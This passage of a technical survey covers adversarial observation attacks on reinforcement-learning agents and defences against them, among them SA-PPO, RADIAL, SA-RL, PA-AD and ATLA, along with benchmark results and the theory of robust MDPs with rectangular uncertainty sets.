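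The theorem takes a maximum over all states, but training sums the penalty only over the states the agent visited. An attack may push the agent into states it never saw in training, but the first changed action must happen in a state that the normal episode would have reached anyway. The loss from a given starting state is therefore also bounded by 20,000R times the *average* distance over normally visited states, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. Zhang and colleagues' proof uses an average of this kind before replacing it with the maximum. The sum over visited states is thus reasonable to minimise, though the average still has to be below 0.01 for the bound to be informative.

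Trained agents are far from meeting this threshold. For a Gaussian policy, a distance of 0.01 means moving the mean action by about 0.025 standard deviations. The KL bounds that Zhang and colleagues computed for SA-PPO were 0.123 on Hopper, 0.098 on Walker2d and 3.5 on Humanoid, which allow shifts of about 0.5, 0.44 and 2.7 standard deviations. For SA-DDPG on Hopper, false observations can move the action by up to 0.05. Meeting the threshold would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2, on actions that range from −1 to 1. The theorem is a reason to try the penalty, but evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

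### How the agents performed

These are average scores for ordinary PPO and both versions of SA-PPO. In each cell, the first number is the score without an attack and the second is the lowest under any of five attacks:

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO, SGLD | SA-PPO, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 733 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
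| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Both versions were clearly more robust than ordinary PPO, and neither performed much worse than it in normal conditions. The table shows one agent per cell, but Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 of each kind on every robot, and most of the SA-PPO agents beat the typical ordinary PPO agent under attack. SGLD did better than relaxation under attack on all three robots, despite its bug and its weaker guarantee.

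The penalty protected best against the attack it resembles. On Hopper, MAD reduced the relaxation-trained agent's score only to 3,443, but Robust Sarsa, which is designed to lower return, reduced it to 1,236. The KL bounds are also a poor guide to these losses. Humanoid had by far the largest bound but kept 73% of its score under the strongest attack, while Hopper had a much smaller bound and kept 33%. This may be partly because the bounds are looser for Humanoid, whose observations have 376 components. But a small change of action can also topple a one-legged robot like Hopper, and the penalty doesn't distinguish changes that do this from harmless ones.

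SA-DDPG also improved the score under the strongest attack on all five tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the median agent's score rose from 142 to about 2,000 with SGLD.

For SA-DQN, Zhang and colleagues also report the action certification rate, the share of actions during play that provably no false observation within ε can change. Both versions below used ε = 1/255, and the scores are under a ten-step PGD attack:

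| Game | Score, gradient search | Score, relaxation | Certified actions, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 23.7 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,006 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 20,402 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

Agents trained with a gradient search had a certification rate of zero in every game. The rate was zero because the relaxation's bounds were too loose to prove anything about a network that had not trained with them. It does not mean an attacker could change all the agents' actions, since the Pong agent kept its perfect score.

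When every action in an episode is certified, so is the score, at least for the starting conditions tested. Certifying only some of the actions gives a much weaker assurance, because one changed action can alter the rest of the game. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, tested SA-DQN on RoadRunner and certified 60% of its actions. When the agent then took, at each step, the action with the lowest Q-value among those the bounds could not rule out, it scored zero. A real attacker might be unable to force all those actions, but the certificates could not exclude a score of zero.

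### RADIAL: bounding the training loss

Oikarinen and colleagues' method, RADIAL, uses convex relaxation to bound how large the training loss could become under attack, rather than how far the action can move.

PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. An action's advantage is an estimate of how much better it was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Leaving aside PPO's limit on large updates, the loss for one action is −ρA, where A is the advantage and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. RADIAL computes the range of ρ over all false observations in B(s), then uses the lowest value when A is positive and the highest when A is negative. If ρ can range from 0.7 to 1.2, an action with an advantage of 2 contributes −1.4 to the loss, and one with an advantage of −2 contributes 2.4.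 This gives an upper bound on the loss under any allowed perturbation, and training minimises a weighted average of this bound and the ordinary loss.

An action with an advantage near zero hardly affects the bound, so RADIAL, unlike SA-PPO, partly accounts for which action changes matter. But the advantages come from episodes without attacks, so a bound on this loss does not bound worst-case return.

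For DQN, RADIAL penalises overlap between the possible Q-values of different actions. The penalty for each rival action y is:

[Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)] × max { 0, upper bound on Q(ŝ, y) − lower bound on Q(ŝ, a) + margin }.

Here a is the action taken, and the margin is half the difference in the first bracket. If y has the higher Q-value, the penalty is zero.

The earlier car has Q-values of 100 for driving straight on, 98 for slowing down and −500 for crossing into oncoming traffic. If the bounds allow each value to move by 320 either way, slowing down overlaps more with driving on than crossing does. But its value differs from that of driving on by only 2, so its penalty is 2 × 639 = 1,278, while the penalty for crossing into traffic is 600 × 340 = 204,000. With the same bounds, SA-DQN's penalty would count only the action whose value could exceed that of driving on by the most, which is slowing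 down, a harmless mistake.

Oikarinen and colleagues also criticise SA-DQN's fixed margin, which they say is 1. When two actions' true values differ by less than that, the network can minimise the penalty only by exaggerating the difference. In a test episode of Freeway, SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values.

On RoadRunner, RADIAL scored 23,820 under a PGD attack five times as large as the one it trained for, compared with 3,350 for SA-DQN. Its results on robots are harder to judge. On Walker2d with ε = 0.075, it scored 4,475 compared with 3,264 for SA-PPO, but this test used the MAD attack rather than the stronger Robust Sarsa attack. Andam and colleagues also found that RADIAL's published code minimises a different loss from the one in the paper, so it is unclear which loss produced the results. In their reimplementation, RADIAL and SA-PPO each took about twice as long to train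 as ordinary PPO.

### When the right action changes between nearby states

A car approaching an amber light should brake if it has room to stop and keep going if it does not. The correct action therefore switches from full braking to none within a few centimetres. A policy whose action has to change smoothly will brake only partly near that point and may stop the car in the middle of the junction.

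Some of this loss is unavoidable under attack. If an attacker can shift the position reading across the line, no policy can respond correctly on both sides, and the best plan is probably to approach more slowly. When nobody is attacking, the reading is accurate, so the half-braking has no benefit.

The conflict is sharper with discrete actions. If an action is certified at one observation, it must be best at every observation within ε. So the action cannot change along a chain of certified observations, each within ε of the last. Pong can reach 100% certification and still be playable because its screens do not form such chains. When the ball moves by one pixel, some pixels change by far more than the ε of 1/255. With a larger ε, or a sensor whose readings vary continuously, a certified policy would have less room to change its action.

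Too strict a penalty can make an agent perform badly. RADIAL normally requires a margin of half the difference between two Q-values. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised this to three-quarters, the RoadRunner score without an attack fell from 44,495 to 4,870, and it was the same under every attack they tried. They suspect that the agent had settled on some simple policy, which would be perfectly robust by the penalty's measure but of little use.

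Even at normal settings, the penalty can lower the return when there is no attack. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, ordinary PPO scored 5,566 without an attack, RADIAL 4,724 and SA-PPO 4,175. Ordinary PPO also stayed ahead under the MAD attack until the perturbations exceeded half the budget used to train the other two. In Freeway, SA-DQN's fully certified agent scored 30, compared with 34 for an ordinary DQN. But smoothness can also improve the return, as it did on Humanoid. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites similar gains from a smoothness penalty in 2020, for DDPG and for TRPO, a forerunner of PPO.

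Researchers who want smooth robot movements, rather than protection from attackers, have met the same problem. One approach limits a policy's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) recount in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* that the field moved from global to local limits because global ones left policies unable to express the behaviour they needed.

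*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that smoothness penalties usually reduce performance because they constrain the action in many directions at once, including directions in which the state may never move. Its method, CATS, penalises changes in action from one time step to the next and ignores other nearby states. In most of the tests, its policies were about as insensitive to observation noise as those trained with several penalties on nearby states. However, the paper measured sensitivity to random noise, whereas an attacker would look for the directions that CATS leaves unconstrained.

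## Adversaries that plan over a whole episode

A planning adversary chooses a sequence of false observations, much as the agent chooses a sequence of actions. The adversary can therefore use the same methods that trained the agent.

### The attacker's own MDP

Suppose that the agent's policy π no longer changes. The attacker can then treat the agent as part of the environment, because an agent that sees ŝ always takes action a with probability π(a | ŝ). This turns the attack into an ordinary MDP:

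- The states are the true states s of the task.
- The actions are the false observations ŝ in B(s).
- The transition probabilities are P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a), summing over a.
- The reward at each step is the negative of the agent's reward.

*Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) sets out this formulation. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the best policy in this MDP is the worst observation attack on π. Known results about MDPs therefore imply that a finite task always has a worst attack that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

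Let V(s) be the agent's expected return from s under the worst attack. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

In a small task, one can start with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly apply the right-hand side to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 460 sweeps reduce it a hundredfold.

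Russo and Proutiere also show that the worst false observation ŝ at state s minimises Σ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the return from taking a and then continuing *under attack*. Critic attacks minimise the same sum, but they compute Q as if no further attack follows. With a perfect critic, this is equivalent to starting from an attacker who does nothing and running only one round of policy iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy.

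### A two-step example

An episode starts in state s1, and the discount factor is 1. Action a1 leads to s2 with no reward, while a2 ends the episode with a reward of 4. In s2, a1 gives a reward of 10 and a2 gives none, and the episode ends either way. The agent picks a1 with probability 0.8 in s1 and 0.9 in s2, so its expected return is 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0.

By choosing false observations, the attacker can set the probability of a1 anywhere from 0.6 to 1 in s1 and from 0.2 to 1 in s2.

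| Attacker | Chance of a1 in s1 | Chance of a1 in s2 | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| Per-state | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Planning | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Without an attack, in s1, a1 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and a2 is worth 4. A per-state attacker therefore discourages a1 in s1, whether it aims to make the best action less likely, make the worst action more likely or minimise a critic's estimate. It also discourages a1 in s2, which leaves an expected return of 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8.

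A planning attacker works backwards from s2, where the lowest return it can force is 0.2 × 10 = 2, less than the 4 the agent gets by stopping early. The attacker should therefore make sure the agent reaches s2, even though this means encouraging the action that looks best. A second round of policy iteration would find this plan, because a critic fitted under the per-state attack would assign a1 in s1 a value of 2 instead of 9.

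The MAD attack, which maximizes the change in the action distribution, is unreliable here. By total variation, lowering the probability of a1 in s1 from 0.8 to 0.6 is as large a change as raising it to 1, so MAD could choose either. By KL divergence, reducing an action's probability to 0 counts as an infinite change, so MAD would raise the probability of a1 to 1 in both states. The agent would then earn 10, more than it earns without an attack.

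The example is a numerical case of a proof by Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* Lemma 25 in their appendix D.3 covers attacks that make the best action less likely, such as Huang and colleagues' use of FGSM. It shows that in some tasks no solution to that objective is a worst attack. The proof needs the reward for stopping to lie between what s2 is worth with and without an attack, here 2 < 4 < 9. (One of the printed conditions has r₂ where it should have r₁.)

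Lemmas 26 to 28 cover attacks that promote the worst action, minimise a critic's estimate or maximise the change in the distribution. These lemmas are weaker, showing only that the solutions to each objective can include attacks that are not the worst. In one of the proofs, an attacker raises the probability of the worst of three actions but has no rule for which other action should become less likely. It may therefore take the probability from the middling action instead of the best one, which leaves the agent with more reward.

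The lemmas don't establish how much weaker a per-state attack is in a realistic task than one that plans over the whole episode. That depends on how often an adversary can lead the agent into states that are good normally but bad under attack, which only experiments can show.

### SA-RL: learning the attack by trial and error

Solving the Bellman equation directly requires a list of states, which is out of the question for a robot or a video game. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a second neural network as the attacker. Later papers call the method SA-RL. At each step:

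1. The attacker's network takes the true state s and outputs a change Δ.
2. The attacker adds Δ to s and clips the result so that it lies in B(s).
3. The agent acts on this false observation, and the simulator returns a reward r and the next state.
4. The attacker stores −r as its own reward. After each batch of steps, PPO updates its network.

The attacker never needs the agent's gradients or weights, only a copy of the agent to run. But Δ has as many components as the observation, which is 111 for Ant, the four-legged robot, and 28,224 for an Atari agent. The attacker has to discover by trial and error which combinations of changes affect the agent, and then which of those lower the return.

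Russo and Proutiere had faced the same difficulty. They trained their attackers with DDPG, which can handle large continuous action spaces, and suggested shrinking the problem where possible. In Pong, for example, an attacker can work with the positions of the ball and the two paddles instead of the pixels. This requires knowledge of the game, and many tasks have no such short description.

### PA-AD: choosing an action, then finding the observation

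Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, splits the attack in two. A "director" network decides what the agent should do, and an "actor" finds a false observation that makes the agent do it. Despite its name, the actor is a gradient search and learns nothing. Against an agent that always takes its most probable action, each step goes as follows:

1. The director sees the true state and picks a target action â.
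2. The actor searches B(s) for the ŝ that maximises π(â | ŝ) minus the probability of the likeliest other action.
3. The agent acts on ŝ, and the director receives the negative of the agent's reward.

So in Pong, the director chooses among six actions instead of adjusting every pixel. For a robot, it picks a target vector of joint torques â, and the actor minimises the distance ‖π(ŝ) − â‖.

In principle, this division does not weaken the attack, because two false observations that produce the same action have the same effect on the return. Against an agent that acts at random, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows. The largest shift makes sense because, if the probabilities in one state move along a straight line while the rest of the policy stays fixed, the return either never rises or never falls,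 so its lowest point is at one end. In the two-step example, the director would choose "towards a1" in s1 and "towards a2" in s2, and the actor would reach 1.0 and 0.2.

Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director, paired with an exact actor, produces a worst-case attack, but their experiments approximate both. Against ordinary Atari agents, the actor takes a single FGSM step. Against agents with stochastic policies, it also solves a relaxed version of its problem, for which the proof no longer holds. Reinforcement learning is also not guaranteed to find the best director.

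### How much more damage planning does

These are average returns of ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes. Every attack on a given robot has the same budget.

| Robot | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

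The gap between per-state attacks and learned attackers is largest on Ant. Robust Sarsa, the strongest per-state attack, nearly stops the robot, leaving a small positive return. The learned attackers make it walk backwards. This fits the theory, because a robot that has stopped can lose little more at any single step, but an attacker who controls the next thousand steps can make it do something worse than standing still. PA-AD does better than SA-RL on three of the four robots, with the widest margin on Ant, which has by far the longest observation. SA-RL is stronger on HalfCheetah.

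The Atari results show that a correct objective does not guarantee a strong attack. On Pong, Sun and colleagues attacked a DQN that scores a perfect 21, using ε = 0.0002, about a twentieth of the gap between neighbouring grey levels. Huang and colleagues' per-state attack lowered the score to −10. SA-RL, whose objective is exactly right, only lowered it to 20, about the same as random noise did. PA-AD lowered it to −21, the minimum possible, with the same number of training steps as SA-RL.

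In 13 Atari tests, SA-RL never beat the simple per-state attack, and PA-AD beat every other attack. SA-RL can also fail in small problems such as MountainCar, whose state has only two numbers. There, SA-RL reduced a DQN's score to −128, while PA-AD reduced it to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200. This is probably because the game's reward carries little information, so an attacker exploring at random seldom learns which changes matter.

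The strength of a learned attacker is also sensitive to its training settings. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL attackers on Walker2d with 216 combinations of learning rates and other settings. Most left the agent with a return between 4,000 and 4,500, about what it earns without an attack, and only one reduced it to between 1,000 and 2,000. With PA-AD, about a fifth of the combinations reduced the return below 2,000. Someone who trained a single SA-RL attacker with plausible settings would very probably have concluded that this agent was robust. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers against each agent in their 2021 tests and reported the strongest.

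PA-AD also exposed weaknesses in agents trained with the penalties of the last section. With ε = 3/255, RADIAL's RoadRunner agent scored 9,808 points under a 30-step PGD version of the per-state attack but only 1,366 under PA-AD. However, no attack with ε = 1/255 noticeably affected SA-DQN on BankHeist. That agent had certificates for nearly all its actions, so even an attacker that planned ahead could rarely change them.

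### Training the agent and the attacker in turn

Adversarial training with gradient attacks had failed on robots trained with PPO, but a strong attacker makes it possible to try again. Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) in the same 2021 paper as SA-RL. The agent and the attacker both start untrained and take turns learning until training ends. The agent plays a batch of episodes against the current attacker, and PPO updates the agent. Then the attacker plays a batch against the updated agent, and PPO updates the attacker.

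The agent has to learn its value estimates from the false observations, because it will see those when deployed. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they trained the estimates on the true states instead.

They also tried giving the agent a memory, using a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next. Each cell in the table below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any of six attacks, including SA-RL. Both numbers are for the agent with median robustness among 21 training runs.

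| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO, memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
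| ATLA, memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

All the ATLA agents learned to walk, so a stronger attacker did not make training collapse. But in the paper's table, ATLA alone was less robust than SA-PPO on every robot, although the text puts it ahead on Hopper and Walker2d. Memory clearly helped agents that trained with an attacker but did little for those that trained without one. Combining ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty gave the best results on all four robots.

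Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two weaknesses. The neural network may respond erratically to tiny changes in its input, which a penalty can correct. The policy may also be poorly suited to acting on perturbed observations, however smooth the network is, and correcting that requires training on such observations. On Hopper, they raised the weight of SA-PPO's penalty up to 1.0 but never matched ATLA's robustness, and the largest weight reduced the return without an attack to 1,436.

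Sun and colleagues then put PA-AD in the place of SA-RL and called the result PA-ATLA. They tested it beside SA-PPO and the best version of ATLA, this time with PA-AD among the attacks:

| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA, memory and penalty | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 / 856 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,449 / 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 4,178 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 / 2,512 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 6,289 / 3,840 |
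| Ant | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,359 / 220 | 5,469 / 2,986 |

ATLA's Ant agent still earned a return of 3,765 under the hundreds of attackers in the 2021 tests, but one new kind of attacker cut that to 220. A new kind of attacker could also lower PA-ATLA's returns, because an agent that trains against one kind of attacker learns partly to beat that kind. On Hopper, PA-ATLA earned 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, compared with ATLA's 1,772 under SA-RL.

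The improvement over the smoothness penalty was smaller on image inputs. In BankHeist, an A2C agent trained with PA-ATLA scored 862 under PA-AD with ε = 1/255, compared with 836 for the penalty and 436 for ordinary training. With ε = 3/255, the scores were 757, 644 and 284.

The main drawback of alternating training is the extra simulator time, because the attacker needs its own batches of experience. ATLA used 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where ordinary PPO used 2 million. On Ant, both used 10 million. The extra steps do not explain the gain in robustness, as Zhang and colleagues found that training PPO for longer made no difference under strong attacks. A better attacker somewhat reduces the number of steps needed. When both methods were trained for only 5 million steps on Ant, PA-ATLA earned a return of 2,403 under the PA-AD attack, while ATLA fell to −18.

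Testing an agent can take more steps than training it. Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD attackers against a robot agent and reported results for the strongest. In their timing comparison, one attacker on Ant trained for 5 million steps, which took 3.8 hours. Fifty such runs would take 250 million steps, 25 times the number that ATLA used to train the agent.

### Why there may be no best policy without memory

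ATLA looks for a policy that does well against its own worst attacker. The three-state task from Zhang and colleagues, which the first section mentioned, shows why there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state. The agent can stay or move on, and moving takes it from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. It earns 1 whenever it moves out of S1 or stays in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can report any state as any other, and γ is 0.99. (The paper's list of transitions contains misprints, but its computed values match this description.)

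An agent that always stays earns 100 from S2 and S3, the maximum possible, and 0 from S1. An agent that tosses a coin at every step earns 50 from each state. Neither policy is better everywhere, and no third policy can do at least as well as both from every state. To earn 100 from S2, an agent must never move while it is there. But the attacker can make S2 look like S1, so the agent must not move when it sees S1 either. If it starts in S1, it therefore stays there and earns 0.

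The example also shows that a random policy can do better than any deterministic one. From S1, the best deterministic policy moves at every step and earns about 34. Moving with probability 1/2 earns 50, and moving with probability 1/10 earns about 61. This can't happen in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

An agent with memory can do better still. If it knows that it starts in S1, it can ignore its observations, move once and then stay forever, which earns the full 100 whatever the attacker does. A policy without memory cannot carry out this plan because it has no record of whether it has already moved.

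An agent facing a fixed attacker is in a partially observable MDP, in which the attacker's rule determines how observations depend on states. Past observations and actions help the agent infer its true state. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper illustrates this with an agent in a small grid with traps, where the attacker can shift the reported position by one cell. Under this attack, the best policy for the undisturbed grid repeatedly ran into a trap. That policy was a plain table of actions, so the failure did not come from a neural network. A solver for partially observable problems computed a policy with eight memory states that avoided almost all the harm.

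That policy was a response to one particular attacker, who could have changed tactics in turn. In the three-state task, suppose the attacker always reports S1 as S2, and both other states as S1. An agent that trains against this attacker learns to move when it sees S2 and stay when it sees S1, and it earns 100 from every state. If the attacker then reports every state correctly, an agent in S1 stays there forever and earns nothing. Alternating training lets the attacker make such a switch during training, but the process isn't guaranteed to converge.

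### How hard the best defence is to compute

Attack and defence differ sharply in difficulty. McMahan and colleagues extend the attacker's MDP to every point where an attacker can interfere by treating each of the four exchanges within a time step as its own step. The discount factor becomes γ^(1/4), since four of these steps make up one real step. The enlarged MDP is only polynomially bigger than the original task, so the attacker's problem can still be solved in polynomial time. If the agent has a memory, the attacker's MDP must track that too, and the MDP grows with the size of the table that describes the agent's policy.

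In these results, efficiency is relative to the number of states. A game screen has so many possible states that even an algorithm that is efficient in this sense is impractical, so attackers use methods like SA-RL and PA-AD instead.

Finding a defence whose return is within a fixed margin of the best is NP-hard, even if both sides may use only what they currently see. The problem is hard even against a single known attack, because the agent must then solve a partially observable MDP, and approximating the best memoryless policy for one is NP-hard in general. The best defence may also need the entire history of observations, which a policy could not store in full over a long episode.

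The difficulty comes from the false observations. If the agent sees the true state and the attacker can only alter its actions or the state itself, an optimal defence can be computed in polynomial time. In a task of fixed length, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state, it finds the attacker's most harmful reply to each action the agent might take, then selects the action whose worst outcome is best. The resulting values serve as the future returns for the step before.

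McMahan and colleagues tested their methods on a 10 × 10 grid with pools of lava, where the attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored corners. The best policy for the undisturbed grid passed through one of these corners. Its return fell from 3 to −100 when the attacker falsified observations, and to −160 when the attacker altered actions. The computed defence avoided both corners and still earned 3, because an equally short path ran between them.

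## Worst-case return when uncertainty is independent at each state

An agent that sees the true state can plan backwards from the end of the task, preparing at each state for the worst that can happen next. McMahan and colleagues' grid defence did this against an attacker. Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) had used the same idea much earlier to plan with imperfect estimates of transition probabilities. It works for robust MDPs if the adversary's choice at one state never restricts its choices at other states. This condition is called rectangularity, a name Iyengar took from work in economics by Epstein and Schneider.

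### Two kinds of rectangular set

In a rectangle, any allowed x can go with any allowed y. An uncertainty set U is rectangular in the same sense, and the literature uses two versions:

- An **sa-rectangular** set is a product of sets U(s, a), one for each state-action pair. The adversary picks the next-state probabilities for each pair from U(s, a), whatever it picks for other pairs.
- An **s-rectangular** set is a product of sets U(s), one for each state. A member of U(s) fixes the probabilities for all the actions at s together, so the adversary's choices for two actions at one state can depend on each other.

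Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) introduced the more general version.

Suppose a car must cross several bridges, each with an unknown side wind. Wind from the left endangers a car in the right lane by pushing it towards the edge, and wind from the right endangers a car in the left lane. If the wind on each bridge is independent of the others but blows the same way in both lanes, the uncertainty set is s-rectangular. An sa-rectangular set lets the wind blow from whichever side is worse for the lane the car has chosen. If the same unknown wind blows on all the bridges, the set is not rectangular.

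### The robust Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the best worst-case return the agent can secure from state s. For an sa-rectangular set, it satisfies:

V(s) = max over a of { min over p in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] }.

Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. For an s-rectangular set, the agent first commits to a distribution over actions, and the adversary then chooses the probabilities for all the actions at once:

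V(s) = max over π(· | s) of { min over P in U(s) of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] }.

For example, suppose an agent can take a certain 6 or try a route of two steps, which pays 10 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. There is no discounting. Each step fails with probability 0.1, so the route is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and the agent should try it. Now suppose that each failure probability may independently rise to 0.3. The equation gives the new answer by working backwards:

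1. Before the second step, the adversary does most harm by choosing 0.3, which leaves 0.7 × 10 = 7.
2. Before the first step, success leads to a state worth 7 and failure to nothing. The adversary again chooses 0.3, which leaves 0.7 × 7 = 4.9.
3. At the start, the agent compares 4.9 with 6 and takes the certain 6.

Two small minimisations were enough to find the worst case over every combination of failure probabilities. The main benefit of rectangularity is that the adversary can minimise the overall return by solving a separate minimisation at each state (or at each state-action pair if the set is sa-rectangular).

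A per-state attack also solves one problem at a time, but it leaves out the future worst-case value V(s′). In the route example, an adversary that counted only the immediate reward would have no reason to disturb the first step, which gives no reward whether it succeeds or fails. It would disturb only the second step, so the route would seem to be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and the agent would wrongly choose it.

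Using an ordinary critic's future value, which assumes no disturbance, is also not enough. In the last section's two-step example, that mistake led the attacker to steer the agent away from s2, where the attacker could have done more harm.

The first section distinguished an adversary that chooses once for the whole episode from one that can choose again at every step. Iyengar proved that, under rectangularity, the two do equal harm to a policy that depends only on the current state. This is because the probabilities that are worst on one visit to a state are also worst on every later visit.

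### Why repeated updates converge

We can solve the equation by starting with any estimate of V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state. The proof compares two estimates, V and W, that differ by at most d at any state.

For a fixed action and fixed probabilities p, replacing W with V changes the sum by at most γd, because p only averages the differences. When the adversary chooses p, it can still choose under V the p that is worst under W, and that p gives at most γd more under V. So the minimum under V exceeds the minimum under W by at most γd, and the same holds with V and W swapped. For the same reason, the maximum over actions also changes by at most γd.

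Each sweep therefore multiplies the distance between any two estimates by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution, and k sweeps reduce the initial error to at most γᵏ times its size.

Robust value iteration converges at the same rate as value iteration on an ordinary MDP. In a technical report that preceded the article, Iyengar (2002) solved random problems with rewards between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, stopping when a sweep changed no value by more than about a millionth. Ordinary and robust problems both took about 154 sweeps, whether they had 200 states or 2,000. This is close to what the theory predicts, since 10 × 0.9¹⁵³ is about a millionth.

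An error in the estimated values can cause a larger loss in the worst-case return of the policy chosen from them. Grand-Clément shows that if the estimate is within ε of the solution at every state, the policy is within 2γε/(1 − γ) of the best, which is 198ε at γ = 0.99. For the same γ, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting estimate of zero, finding a policy within 1 of the best worst-case return takes up to about 985 sweeps.

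The sweeps can converge to a wrong answer. When U links the states, they still converge, but to the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains U, which may be lower than the true worst case. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that rectangular sets are the only ones for which equations of this kind give the correct worst-case return in general.

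### When the policy must randomise

With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary minimises separately for each action, so each action in a state has its own worst-case value. Choosing an action at random earns a weighted average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

With an s-rectangular set, the agent may have to randomise. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions until it finishes a task. Action a1 finishes the task with probability p, and a2 with probability 1 − p. Finishing is worth 1 with a1 and 2 with a2, and γ is 1/2. The adversary may choose any p from 0 to 1.

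If the agent always takes a1, the adversary sets p = 0 and the agent never finishes. If it always takes a2, the adversary sets p = 1, with the same result. If the agent instead takes a1 with probability x, its return is 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) at p = 0 and 2x/(1 + x) at p = 1, and the lower of these is its worst case. The best x makes the two returns equal. It is √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and guarantees a return of about 0.85.

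Randomising helps because the adversary must choose p without knowing which action the agent will draw. This is realistic for a side wind, which doesn't depend on which lane the car takes. An sa-rectangular set would let the adversary make both actions fail, and every policy would then have a worst-case return of zero.

The agent seldom has to mix many actions. Grand-Clément shows that the number of actions it needs is at most one more than the number of independent directions in which U(s) can vary. In this example only p varies, so two actions are enough.

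If an s-rectangular set is also closed and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members, memory cannot improve the worst case. The agent's best guaranteed return is then the same whether it chooses its policy before or after seeing the adversary's model, and an agent that has seen the model faces an ordinary MDP, where memory doesn't help. A single policy is also optimal from every starting state. Without convexity, memory can help, for example when U contains only two models. For sa-rectangular sets, memory cannot help even if the set isn't convex.

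### Observation attacks as a rectangular set

An observation attack on a fixed policy has the same structure. In the attacker's MDP from the last section, showing ŝ in state s gives the next-state probabilities P̂(s′ | s, ŝ). With the policy fixed, no choice of action remains, so one false observation for each state defines a Markov chain, a table of transitions from each state to the next. The row for s depends only on the ŝ that the attacker shows there, and the attacker can pick that ŝ from B(s) whatever it shows in other states. Any allowed row for one state can therefore go with any allowed row for another, and the possible chains form a product set. (The expected reward at s also depends on ŝ, so the attacker picks a row and a reward together.)

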